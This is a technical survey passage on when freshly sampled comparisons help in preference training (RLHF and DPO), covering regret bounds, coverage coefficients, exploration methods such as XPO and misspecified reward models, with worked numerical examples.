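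Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the same arrangement for machines such as helicopters. In their problem, the cost of each state and action is known, and the learner has to model how the machine responds to controls. A planner finds a good controller for the fitted model, and running that controller on the real machine provides new data. In preference training, the result of adding a token to a text is predictable, and the learner must model the reward instead.

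They first considered a model fitted once, to data from some exploration procedure such as watching an expert. If the model's average error on those data is ε and planning is exact, the resulting controller π̂ costs more than a comparison controller π′ by at most

$$M\,\varepsilon\,\frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}$$

The constant M converts prediction errors into costs. For any controller π, c_π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often the exploration data do. The factor for π′ is unavoidable, since nobody can learn to match a controller that operates mainly where there are no data. The factor for π̂ is the weakness of fixed data, because if the model wrongly predicts low costs in a region with few data, the planner will steer the machine there.

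Their iterative version draws half of each round's data from the exploration procedure and half from running the current controller. It refits the model to everything collected so far, and the bound for the best controller becomes

$$M\,c_{\pi'}\,(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$$

where ε_N is the error of the best single model on the pooled data and γ_N is the average regret. The learned controller's factor has vanished because half the data now come from the states it visits. With c_π̂ = 1,000 and c_π′ = 2, the multiplier falls from 501 to 2.

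Ross and Bagnell call the even split crucial when no available model is exactly right. If exploration data were a small fraction of the pool, the fitted model could predict them poorly in exchange for predicting the current controller's data slightly better. On a simulated helicopter, they compared their method with fixed data and with an earlier iterative method that used expert demonstrations only in the first round. For hovering, their method learned good control with all three exploration procedures, while fixed data worked well with only one in each test. The earlier iterative method improved at first, then plateaued, which they attribute to the lack of further demonstrations.

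### Two sources of loss

The same reasoning gives a bound for preference training. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the fitted one, and let J and Ĵ be the KL-penalized objectives with these rewards. The trained policy π̂ maximizes Ĵ, while the best policy π* maximizes J. Adding and subtracting the fitted objective gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

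The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy for the fitted reward. In the other two brackets the KL penalties cancel and only the rewards remain:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big]$$

The first term is large when the reward model scores the best policy's responses too low, and the second is large when it scores the trained policy's responses too high. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the exact version, which also subtracts β KL(π* ‖ π̂).

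Optimization makes the second term worse because it favors overrated responses, as Stiennon and colleagues saw with summaries. Fresh comparisons counteract this because the trained policy comes to produce overrated responses often, so labelers soon see them.

Fresh comparisons have no such effect on the first term, which concerns responses from a policy that nobody has yet. Regret counts only errors on pairs that someone has compared, so a reward model can have zero regret and still badly underrate a response that no policy has generated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) finds the same two terms in reinforcement learning from fixed data and proves that the uncertainty behind the first term is impossible to eliminate.

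A developer can also reduce the second term without fresh data by training a pessimistic reward model that gives low scores where evidence is scarce. If r̂ is never above r, the second term cannot be positive. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty was necessary with an ordinary reward model. But pessimism can increase the first term, since it also lowers the scores of good responses that are rare in the data.

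### An example with three responses

Suppose β = 0.5 and a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is ordinary, B is poor, and C is excellent but very rare under the reference policy. The first reward model overrates B and underrates C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Probability under the best policy | 31% | 0.04% | 69% |
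| First fitted reward | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability under the first trained policy | 20% | 80% | 0.0003% |
| Fitted reward after fresh comparisons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability under the second trained policy | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Among 100 pairs sampled from the reference policy, only about two compare A with B. B is worse than A but has a 27 percent chance of winning each comparison, so it wins both about 7 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs can therefore easily overrate B.

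The first trained policy produces B 80 percent of the time. Of its next 100 pairs, about 32 compare A with B, and A should win about 23 of them, whereas the reward model predicted one or two. These labels are enough to show that A is better, with an error of about 0.4 in the estimated score difference. For simplicity, the table assumes that the refitted model gets the difference exactly right.

This removes nearly all the over-scoring. The second term of the bound falls from 3.21 to about zero, and the policy's true loss falls from 2.99 to 0.58. The first term stays at 4.14 because the reward model still gives C a score of 0. (The bound exceeds the actual loss because it leaves out the subtracted KL term.)

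The second trained policy is about a seventh as likely as the reference policy to produce C. It would need to generate about 25,000 pairs to have an even chance of producing C at least once, while the reference policy would need about 3,500. In this example, on-policy sampling corrects the bad response quickly but makes the excellent one harder to find.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can happen with only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy under which online DPO may never find the better response. With constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for up to ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. They emphasize that this failure occurs despite on-policy sampling. Their algorithm, XPO, adds an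 exploration bonus to the DPO loss. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) instead trains a second policy to find informative responses.

### Why one response should come from the reference policy

In the example, the first trained policy still wrote A 20 percent of the time, so its own pairs showed that it overrated B. Once a policy has moved entirely to new responses, its own pairs no longer show such an error. Suppose the reference policy writes A 98 percent of the time and D and E 1 percent each. The true rewards are 2 for A and 1 for each of the others, but the reward model scores both D and E at 5. With β = 0.2, the trained policy writes D and E about equally often and A only 0.0015 percent of the time.

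Nearly all of its pairs then contain only D and E. Labelers choose each about half the time, as the reward model predicts, so refitting to these labels changes nothing. The model has the difference between D and E right but overrates both by four points.

The general reason is that comparisons measure differences. Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the reward model's error on a response. If both responses come from the trained policy, the average squared error in their predicted difference is twice the variance of e under that policy. A constant error has no variance, so these pairs cannot reveal it. If one response y comes from the trained policy and the other, y′, from the reference policy, then

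$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[e]\Big)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\Big[\big(e(y)-e(y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The left side is the square of the over-scoring relative to the reference policy, and it stays small when the errors on such mixed pairs are small. Measuring errors relative to the reference policy does not weaken the bound, because adding a constant to every fitted score raises one of its two terms and lowers the other by the same amount. In the example, nearly every mixed pair would compare D or E with A, and A would win 73 percent of the time instead of the 5 percent that the reward model predicts.

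Xie and colleagues sample their pairs this way. They observe that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers good responses well. Ross and Bagnell's even split serves a similar purpose. Pooling also helps, because the first round's pairs come from the reference policy and may include a few comparisons between its usual responses and the new ones.

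With mixed pairs, a regret bound can at last limit over-scoring. Let ε_N now be the smallest average amount by which a single reward model's log loss exceeds that of the true preference probabilities. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and no true or fitted score difference exceeds R, the average over-scoring per round is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(R)\,\sigma(-R)}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N}{2}}$$

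apart from sampling error. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which turns a small excess log loss into a small error in the predicted probabilities. The factor in front then converts errors in probability into errors in score. With ε_N + γ_N = 0.001, the bound is about 0.11 for R = 1 and 0.49 for R = 3. The conversion gets worse as R grows because the logistic curve flattens, so a large error in score hardly changes the predicted probability.

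### A test of pooling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether a developer should keep old comparisons. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs and scored the results. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a new reward model and used PPO to train a policy against it, starting from the original model each time.

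Wolf and colleagues fitted the reward model to the newest comparisons only, to all comparisons so far, or to a sample from all rounds that was the size of one round. Using all comparisons gave the best results, especially at moderate distances from the original model. But by the fourth round, this meant using four times as many comparisons as either alternative, and the equal-size sample was only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from having more data, which is also their explanation.

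Their results include a cleaner test of fresh responses. When the reward model used only the newest data, it had as many comparisons in round four as in round one, and the policy started from the same model. The gold score became negative in round one once the policy's KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200, but it stayed positive at such distances in round four. The main difference was which policy had written the compared responses, so this supports the idea that fresh comparisons reduce over-scoring. However, they ran this condition only four times, and the same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores.

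Correcting the reward model did not always fix the policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous policy instead of the original model, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy too little variety to improve. The two-term bound does not cover this failure because it assumes each round's policy is the best one for the current reward model.

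Repeated refitting may not settle down. A reward model is stable if refitting it to responses from the policy it produces gives the same reward model. Known convergence results require small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the responses, and PPO does not ensure this. A smaller KL penalty coefficient β makes this requirement harder to meet, because the exact KL-penalized solution divides every change in reward by β. Cheng and Boots's parameter θ expresses a similar condition for DAgger.

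### Which guarantee needs which assumption

Every row of the table assumes enough labels, and the first four rows also assume that the learner is fitted with a no-regret method. The last three rows are about single responses. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that score differences are limited, and that one response in each pair comes from the reference policy.

| Guarantee | Realizability | Consistent and stationary labels | Coverage |
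|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger: some round's policy imitates the expert well on the states it visits | Not needed, but some policy must fit the pooled labels well | Needed in practice, or no policy may fit the pool | Not needed; the learner visits the states itself |
| The reward model predicts the labels about as well as the best single model in hindsight | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The reward model overrates the policy's own responses only slightly, on average over rounds | At least approximately, on the compared pairs | Needed | Not needed |
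| Some round's policy is nearly as good as a chosen comparison policy | At least approximately | Needed | The reference policy must write the comparison policy's responses often enough |
| XPO: some round's policy is nearly the best possible | Needed | Needed | Some single distribution must cover the responses of all candidate policies; the reference policy need not |

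## Coverage and the value of a freshly sampled comparison

People can compare only responses that some policy has written, so the value of a comparison depends on which policy that was. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy π* and its probability under the policy that supplies the data:

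$$C=\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm data}(y\mid x)}$$

In the previous section's example of one excellent but very rare response, the best policy wrote that response 69 percent of the time and the reference policy wrote it 0.01 percent of the time, so the coefficient is about 6,900. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes the coefficient as roughly the number of responses a developer has to sample before a good one turns up by chance. If the reference policy writes a response 20 percent of the time, that response's ratio cannot exceed 5, however weak the KL penalty is.

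Kim and colleagues use a version that suits comparisons better. They describe each response by numerical features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. Two responses with the same features have the same score, and comparing them gives no information about the weights. Their coefficient is therefore based on how much the features vary among a policy's responses. It is the smallest C for which the variance under the target policy is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy, in every direction of the feature space. It never exceeds the simple ratio and can be much smaller.

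Suppose a prompt has only two responses, a good one (G) and an ordinary one (O). The initial policy produces G 1 percent of the time, and the target policy produces it half the time. A single feature is 1 for G and 0 for O, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of G. The variance is 0.0099 under the initial policy and 0.25 under the target, which makes C about 25. A pair is informative only if it contains both responses, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Out of 10,000 pairs from each policy, about 198 from the initial policy and about 5,000 from the target are informative. One comparison sampled from the target is worth about 25 from the initial policy.

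### How one round improves the next

Most earlier theory treats coverage as a fixed property of the initial policy. Kim and colleagues instead follow how it changes during training. They analyze the on-policy DPO of their experiments, which fits each new policy to the newest batch alone, for policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

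This is the linear softmax class, where φ(x, y) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. The reference policy has θ = 0 and the target policy has some unknown θ*.

In each round, the labels limit the average error in the fitted score differences on the pairs that the current policy sampled. Accuracy on those pairs helps only as far as they resemble the target's, and the coverage coefficient converts one kind of accuracy into the other. Write ρ_k for the distance between θ in round k and θ*, and n for the number of comparisons in a batch. With high probability,

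$$\rho_{k+1}^2\;\le\;A\,\frac{C(\rho_k)}{n}$$

where C(ρ) is the worst coefficient of any policy within distance ρ of the target. The factor A collects the other quantities, including the number of features, 1/β² and a logarithm.

A policy close to the target produces similar responses, so C(ρ), which is at most exp(2ρ), falls to 1 as ρ falls to 0. An update that brings the policy closer to the target therefore makes the next batch more informative, which brings the policy closer still. For this to work, the size of the first batch must be at least a constant times C(D), where D is the largest possible distance at the start. Above that threshold, every round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor, such as one half, until only the label noise in a single batch remains. After that, better coverage no longer helps, and reducing the error requires a larger batch.

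In the two-response example, this takes very few rounds. The initial policy is 4.6 away from the target in log-odds. With β = 0.2, G's score is 0.92 higher than O's, so a labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers G 71 percent of the time. A fit to m informative pairs then has a typical error of about 11/√m in log-odds. The table shows three rounds of 10,000 comparisons and assumes that each fit falls short of the target by its typical error.

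| Round | G's share of the sampled responses | Informative pairs | Typical error of the fit | G's share after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 198 | 0.79 | 31% |
| 2 | 31% | 4,300 | 0.17 | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 4,960 | 0.16 | 46% |

The first refresh brings almost all of the benefit. After two rounds and 20,000 labels, the error is 0.17. A developer who kept sampling from the initial policy would need about 217,000 labels to reach the same error. A third round hardly helps, because the policy already produces informative pairs almost as often as the target does.

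Very small batches would not start the process. A first batch of 100 comparisons would contain about two informative pairs, and the typical error would be about 8, larger than the starting distance of 4.6.

### Sample sizes with and without refreshing

Kim and colleagues prove that a learner given only labeled pairs from the initial policy, whatever its training method, needs at least on the order of C(D)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to get within distance ε of θ*. On-policy DPO needs about log(D/ε) rounds and a total of about D²/ε² or C(D)·log(D/ε) comparisons, whichever is larger.

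With C = 10,000 and D = 10, and leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| Desired distance ε | Fixed data from the initial policy | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million |

A developer who wants only a rough approximation gains nothing from refreshing the data, because both methods need extra comparisons once to make up for the initial policy's poor coverage. With fixed data, the developer needs extra comparisons again for every improvement in precision. The figures compare a lower bound for fixed data with an upper bound for on-policy data, so they may understate the difference. In the two-response example, the reduction in comparisons at high precision approaches the full factor of C.

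The proof of the lower bound uses an initial policy that strongly favors one response. For example, with 100 possible responses, the target policy might produce each about equally often, while the initial policy produces one 99.6 percent of the time and the other 99 equally rarely. Each of those 99 then appears in about one of every 11,000 pairs from the initial policy, compared with one in 50 from the target policy. The learner has to rank all the rare responses correctly but hardly ever sees any of them.

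If the fixed data come from a different model, that model's coverage replaces the initial policy's in the bound. This may help explain why fixed data sometimes did well in the experiments. Phi-2 improved slightly when trained on other models' responses and got worse when trained on its own, which is plausible if the other models' responses covered its target better. Measuring coverage by features may also help explain the gains that Geng and colleagues got from pairs written by two small models, since such pairs can still differ in correctness, which is the feature that matters.

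The theory also suggests how to divide a labeling budget among rounds. The batch needed to shrink the distance by a fixed factor is proportional to C(ρ)/ρ². It is large early in training, when coverage is poor, and large again at the end, when the remaining error is small compared with the label noise. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, a developer can use smaller batches in between, and the total number of labels is about the size of the first and last batches combined. The number of rounds before the last batch then depends on log D and no longer on ε. Meta's growing batches for Llama 2 match this schedule only toward the end of training.

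Kim and colleagues also give a method that needs only two rounds and avoids the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen in advance so that no response's predicted score remains much more uncertain than the others. With two possible responses, this distribution gives each a probability of one half, so half of its pairs are informative from the beginning. With d features, about dD²/ε² comparisons are enough. A developer could collect the fixed half before training starts, which would suit slow human labeling. However, computing the distribution requires solving a separate problem over all possible responses to each prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid this.

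### The assumptions behind fast convergence

The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the linear softmax class contains the target. If the class does not contain the target, Kim and colleagues expect a version of the theorem with an additional error term to hold. The theorem also assumes that each label is drawn at random with the true preference probability. If the labeler is biased, the policy converges to that labeler's preferences instead.

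Another assumption is that the target policy's responses vary somewhat in every direction of the feature space, because pairs that never differ in a feature give no information about its weight. The comparison of sample sizes also sets β to about 1/D, which amounts to assuming that the true scores are bounded. Otherwise, an additional factor grows exponentially with βD.

The theorem is useful for understanding how the error changes from round to round, but its constants are far too large for planning how many labels to buy. With the values from the two-response example and 95 percent confidence, the single-round bound requires a batch of about 18 million comparisons, although the direct calculation shows that 10,000 are plenty.

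Part of the error comes from the labels, because a choice between two responses is a noisy sign of which has the higher score. If the labeler is a reward model, a developer can use the difference between its scores directly. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough on-policy rounds, the error then falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a limit set by the reward model's own error. A fresh pair therefore gives more information when a reward model scores it than when a person chooses, but the information is about the reward model.

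### Greedy sampling and the top-ranked response

Two other results suggest a much smaller difference between on-policy and fixed data. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study a learner that refits a reward model to all comparisons so far, then uses the policy that maximizes that model's reward minus a KL penalty. Each round, it compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. They call the method greedy because the learner acts on its current estimates without adding a bonus for exploration.

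Their regret is the total gap in KL-penalized reward between the best policy and the policies the learner used. They prove that it grows only in proportion to log N when the class of reward models contains the true one. The proof relies on the penalty to reduce the effect of small errors in the scores. Without a penalty, a small error can make the learner switch from one response to another and lose about as much reward as the size of the error. With the penalty, a small error changes the probabilities only slightly, and near the best policy such changes have little effect on the objective. The loss in a round is at most the average squared error divided by β, so with β = 1 an error of 0.1 leads to a loss of at most 0.01. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/n over the rounds, and the sum of 1/n up to N is about log N, as in the guessing game.

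If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy always covers the target to some extent, because the best policy for any reward model changes each reference probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β). But the regret bound contains this factor, which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. With β = 0.1 and every other constant set to 1, the bound on average regret takes about 276,000 rounds to fall below 1, the largest possible difference in score. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling did nearly as well as methods with exploration bonuses in simulations with six responses, but they used β = 1, where the factor hardly matters.

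The same analysis shows that greedy learning from a fixed dataset needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to lose at most ε in penalized reward. The on-policy bound implies the same rate, apart from logarithms. The C/ε² of Kim and colleagues agrees with this rate because their ε is a distance between parameters, and the penalized reward that a policy loses is at most β times the square of that distance. The remaining difference is the factor C, which Wu and colleagues treat as part of the constant. For fixed data, their constant includes the dataset's coverage of the reference policy and a term that reaches about 79 billion at β = 0.1.

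Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers an easier goal. A developer who uses the reward model to pick one response needs it to rank the best response first, but doesn't need every probability to be right. Kang measures how much less reward the top-ranked response earns than the best one, and assumes that in every candidate reward model the best response leads all others by some minimum gap. A wrong choice then requires an error of at least a certain size, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

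With fixed data from the reference policy, about log(1/ε) comparisons are therefore enough for an expected loss of ε. For example, if the expected loss falls as exp(−0.05n), reducing it to a hundredth of its current value takes about 92 more comparisons. If it fell as 1/n, the same reduction would require increasing the total number of comparisons 100-fold. With on-policy data, the total expected loss stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

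These theorems give no reason to prefer fresh responses. For pairs, the guaranteed rate of learning from on-policy data even contains an additional factor of exp(−8B/β), where B is the largest absolute score. With B = 1 and β = 0.5, this factor is about one in nine million. It comes from a cautious step in the proof, which allows for a current policy that rarely writes the responses that matter. Coverage also affects the rate for fixed data, because that rate depends on how clearly comparisons from the reference policy separate a right ranking from a wrong one. In the two-response example, only 2 percent of those comparisons bear on the ranking.

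The minimum gap is a strong assumption for text, where changing a comma in the best answer gives another answer that is almost as good. Kang argues that the condition should apply to differences that people can reliably notice. In a simulation with six responses, the top choice was almost always right well before round 100. But the reference policy sampled each response equally often, so the simple coverage ratio could not exceed 6. The simulation supports the distinction between finding the best response and learning the full policy, but it provides little evidence about rare responses.

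### Where a learner has to explore

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes when on-policy sampling is enough. Its method uses a main policy, which is the best KL-penalized policy for the current reward model, and an enhancer, which only provides useful responses for comparison. If an existing dataset covers the target and the reference policy well, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer and no deliberate exploration is necessary. Otherwise, the enhancer should generate responses whose features differ from the main policy's in the directions where the data are least informative.

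Such exploration can find large uncertainties only a limited number of times, because each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction and a space with d features has only d independent directions. With 10 features and standard scaling, a lemma used in the paper implies that the uncertainty of a new comparison can exceed 1 at most 38 times, however many rounds follow. Wu and colleagues sample their pairs the way the method does when coverage is good. Instead of requiring a well-chosen dataset, their proof in effect relies on the coverage that the KL penalty always provides, but the guarantee then worsens as exp(1/β) grows.

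Their positive result is therefore compatible with the failure that Xie and colleagues constructed, in which online DPO may not find the better of two responses for exponentially many rounds. A strong penalty keeps the target close to the reference policy, so ordinary sampling produces the responses the target depends on, but when the penalty is weak, these may include responses that the reference policy almost never generates.

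XPO addresses this by adding a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

The responses ỹ_i come from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus term. Since training minimizes the loss, this term shifts probability away from what the reference policy usually writes and toward other responses. Labelers soon reject the poor ones, which teaches the policy to avoid them, and the policy can find excellent ones that ordinary sampling might have missed.

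The guarantee for XPO depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the candidate policies, not on how well the reference policy covers them. If there are only two possible responses, sampling each half the time covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 2, even if the reference policy produces one of them once in a billion samples. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to this coefficient divided by ε². In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched versions of DPO without an exploration bonus while using significantly less preference data.

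The bonus makes the training objective harder to optimize, since it is no longer convex even for linear softmax policies. Foster and colleagues show that some cost of this kind is unavoidable. They consider algorithms that can use a language model only by sampling from it, and count labels and samples separately. Exploration can make the number of labels independent of the reference policy's coverage. But every such algorithm needs at least on the order of

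$$\min\big\{C,\;\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\big\}$$

samples in the worst case, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For a coefficient of 6,900, as in the example with the excellent but rare response, the bound is of that order. Somebody or something has to generate thousands of responses, although people need not label them all.

Online DPO labels every pair it samples, so poor coverage increases the number of labels it needs. Foster and colleagues propose an alternative, SpannerSampling, which generates many responses from the reference policy and requests labels for only a small, varied selection. As C grows, it needs more samples but no more labels. Their analysis uses numerical rewards, but they say the method extends readily to comparisons. This would suit a developer who pays human raters, because generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge it.

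They also prove that changing the training objective, as XPO does, cannot in general achieve the same combination of few labels and fast computation if the learner explores only with policies from the class it is fitting. Exploring token by token may reduce computation further, under stronger assumptions about how the model represents values. If the target makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the reference policy does, the ratio is about 13,800 for the whole response but only 1.1 for each token.

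The need for exploration does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Some methods drop the assumption of a single score and look for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats on average once the KL penalty is included. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that INPO, a standard iterative method for finding this equilibrium, can also need exponentially many comparisons. In an example with β = 0.02, INPO has at least a 50% chance of staying far from the equilibrium throughout about the first 33,500 comparisons. Wu and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret without the single-score assumption, but again with a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. A version of the method proposed in *Efficient Exploration* achieves logarithmic regret by exploring deliberately, if the developer can solve some additional optimization problems exactly.

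### Why a few refreshes can be enough

In the experiments with automatic judges, a few refreshes often brought most of the gain. Of the results above, only the theorem of Kim and colleagues predicts this. It implies a large improvement when the policy first starts sampling from a better region, after which returns diminish rapidly. The logarithmic regret bound describes long runs and gives much the same rate for fixed data. The results for the top-ranked response predict fast learning from both fixed and freshly sampled data.

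The theorem also fits the failures of weak models. If a model almost never writes a good response, a batch of ordinary size falls below the threshold, and sampling again from a policy that has barely improved does not help. Training on fixed data from better models can improve the model enough for such a batch to meet the threshold, after which its own responses become useful, as Zephyr's did.

The experiments match the theory only partly. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 updates did clearly worse than refreshing at every update. Kim and colleagues report win rates, reward scores and benchmark results for their language models, but not coverage coefficients, so their experiments confirm the predicted outcome more than the mechanism. The proof also requires fixed features, which large networks lack.

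That proof does not use regret. The learner discards its old batches, and each step depends only on the coverage of the policy that generated the newest batch. In the analyses of greedy sampling and XPO, averaging over rounds guarantees that some round's policy is good. But these proofs also need some form of coverage to show that accurate predictions on past pairs lead to a good policy.

A developer could test the two explanations by saving a well-trained policy's responses and their labels, then training a new copy of the initial model on this fixed dataset. If coverage explains the on-policy advantage, most of that advantage should remain without refreshing the data. The controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues comes close to this test, since both of its policies learned from datasets that were complete before training. Raters still preferred the policy whose data included responses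 from improved models, which favors coverage over repeated rounds as the explanation.

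## When no model in the class fits the preferences

The coverage theorems assume realizability, meaning that some model in the class gives exactly the preference probabilities that the labels follow. Under this assumption, fresh responses affect only how quickly a learner finds that model. The assumption can fail because the class is too narrow or because people's choices don't follow any single set of scores. Fresh responses can then also change which model the learner ends up with.

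### Imitation when the class contains the expert

Realizability weakens the classical case for interaction, which is that behavior cloning (copying recorded demonstrations) can lose an amount that grows as H². In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that, under realizability, behavior cloning can match the linear growth of DAgger's bound by minimizing the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the expert's recorded actions. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

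The proof uses whole episodes instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and a deterministic expert disagree at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward, so the learner falls short of the expert by at most Rρ on average, where R is the largest possible total reward. The value of ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both visit the same states until their first disagreement. A learner that disagrees with the expert in few of the recorded episodes will therefore disagree in few episodes when it acts alone.

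For a class of K policies that includes the expert's, and n recorded episodes, the shortfall is with probability 1 − δ at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, a reward of up to 1 per step and 95 percent confidence, this bound is about 0.85 out of a possible 100. The older bound has an extra factor of H and is about 10 even without its constant. The extra factor allows for errors at different steps occurring in different episodes, in which case a per-step error rate of ε could affect a fraction Hε of the episodes. The log loss directly limits the fraction of affected episodes.

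That limit is independent of H only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step has its own parameters, ln K grows with H and DAgger can still do better. For shared parameters, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, falls short by at least a constant times H/n. This happens even though the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 1, which favors DAgger. Without further assumptions about the class, interaction cannot improve on the rate that copying achieves.

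The result is weaker for experts who vary their actions, as people do when they write text. The shortfall then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of episodes needed can grow as H² again, but this limit also applies to interactive methods. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with episode length once rewards were put on a common scale. It did grow when small GPT-2 models learned to complete sequences of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

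Foster and colleagues also describe problems in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to H. The expert's first action may follow a very complicated rule, even though any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. DAgger then has to learn only the correction, whereas copying has to learn the rule. If the expert can say how much each action is worth, as in AggreVaTe, the learner can use that information only in states it reaches itself. A learner that explores deliberately may also find a state the expert never visits that reveals which rule the expert follows. DAgger wouldn't look for such a state. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to help in practice in ways that depend on the problem.

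Without realizability, quadratic growth can return, as Spencer and colleagues also found, unless some policy in the class comes close to the expert over whole episodes, not just on single steps. So on long tasks, the classical argument for interaction applies mainly to learners that cannot represent the expert.

### A target that depends on the sample

Reward models have the same problem, with scores instead of actions. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class contains the true scores, those scores minimize the expected log loss on any mixture of pairs, so changing the mixture affects only the precision of the fit. If either condition fails, the fit converges to the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) explains for maximum-likelihood fits in general. For comparisons, this divergence is an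 average over the pairs in the dataset, so the closest candidate depends on how often each pair occurs.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 30 percent rank them B, C, A, and 10 percent rank them C, B, A. Every rater is perfectly consistent. A beats each of the other responses by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. No three scores produce these figures under the Bradley-Terry model, because if A had the same lead over B and C, then B and C would have equal scores. The best fit when all pairs are equally common is a compromise:

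| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 46% |
| A and C | 60% | 74% |
| B and C | 90% | 76% |

The fitted model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. More labels would not help, since these figures are already calculated for an unlimited number.

A developer now trains a policy on this fit, with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that writes each response a third of the time, and samples responses from it for a second round of comparisons. This first trained policy writes C 5 percent of the time, so 82 percent of the second round's informative pairs compare A with B. The next table gives the fitted scores, with C's set to zero, for the case where both rounds have the same number of informative pairs.

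| Comparisons used in the fit | Score of A | Score of B | Trained policy's shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.03 | 1.17 | 41%, 54%, 5% |
| Both rounds pooled | 1.21 | 1.05 | 55%, 40%, 5% |
| Second round alone | 1.41 | 1.09 | 63%, 33%, 4% |

A now comes first, whether or not the developer keeps the old comparisons. If the first round had 1,000 comparisons of each pair, 500 more between A and B would be enough to bring A level with B. For a policy that writes A and B equally often, the order changes once C makes up less than 25 percent of its responses. The ranking changed only because the policy has nearly stopped writing C, the worst response, and the raters' preferences are the same as before.

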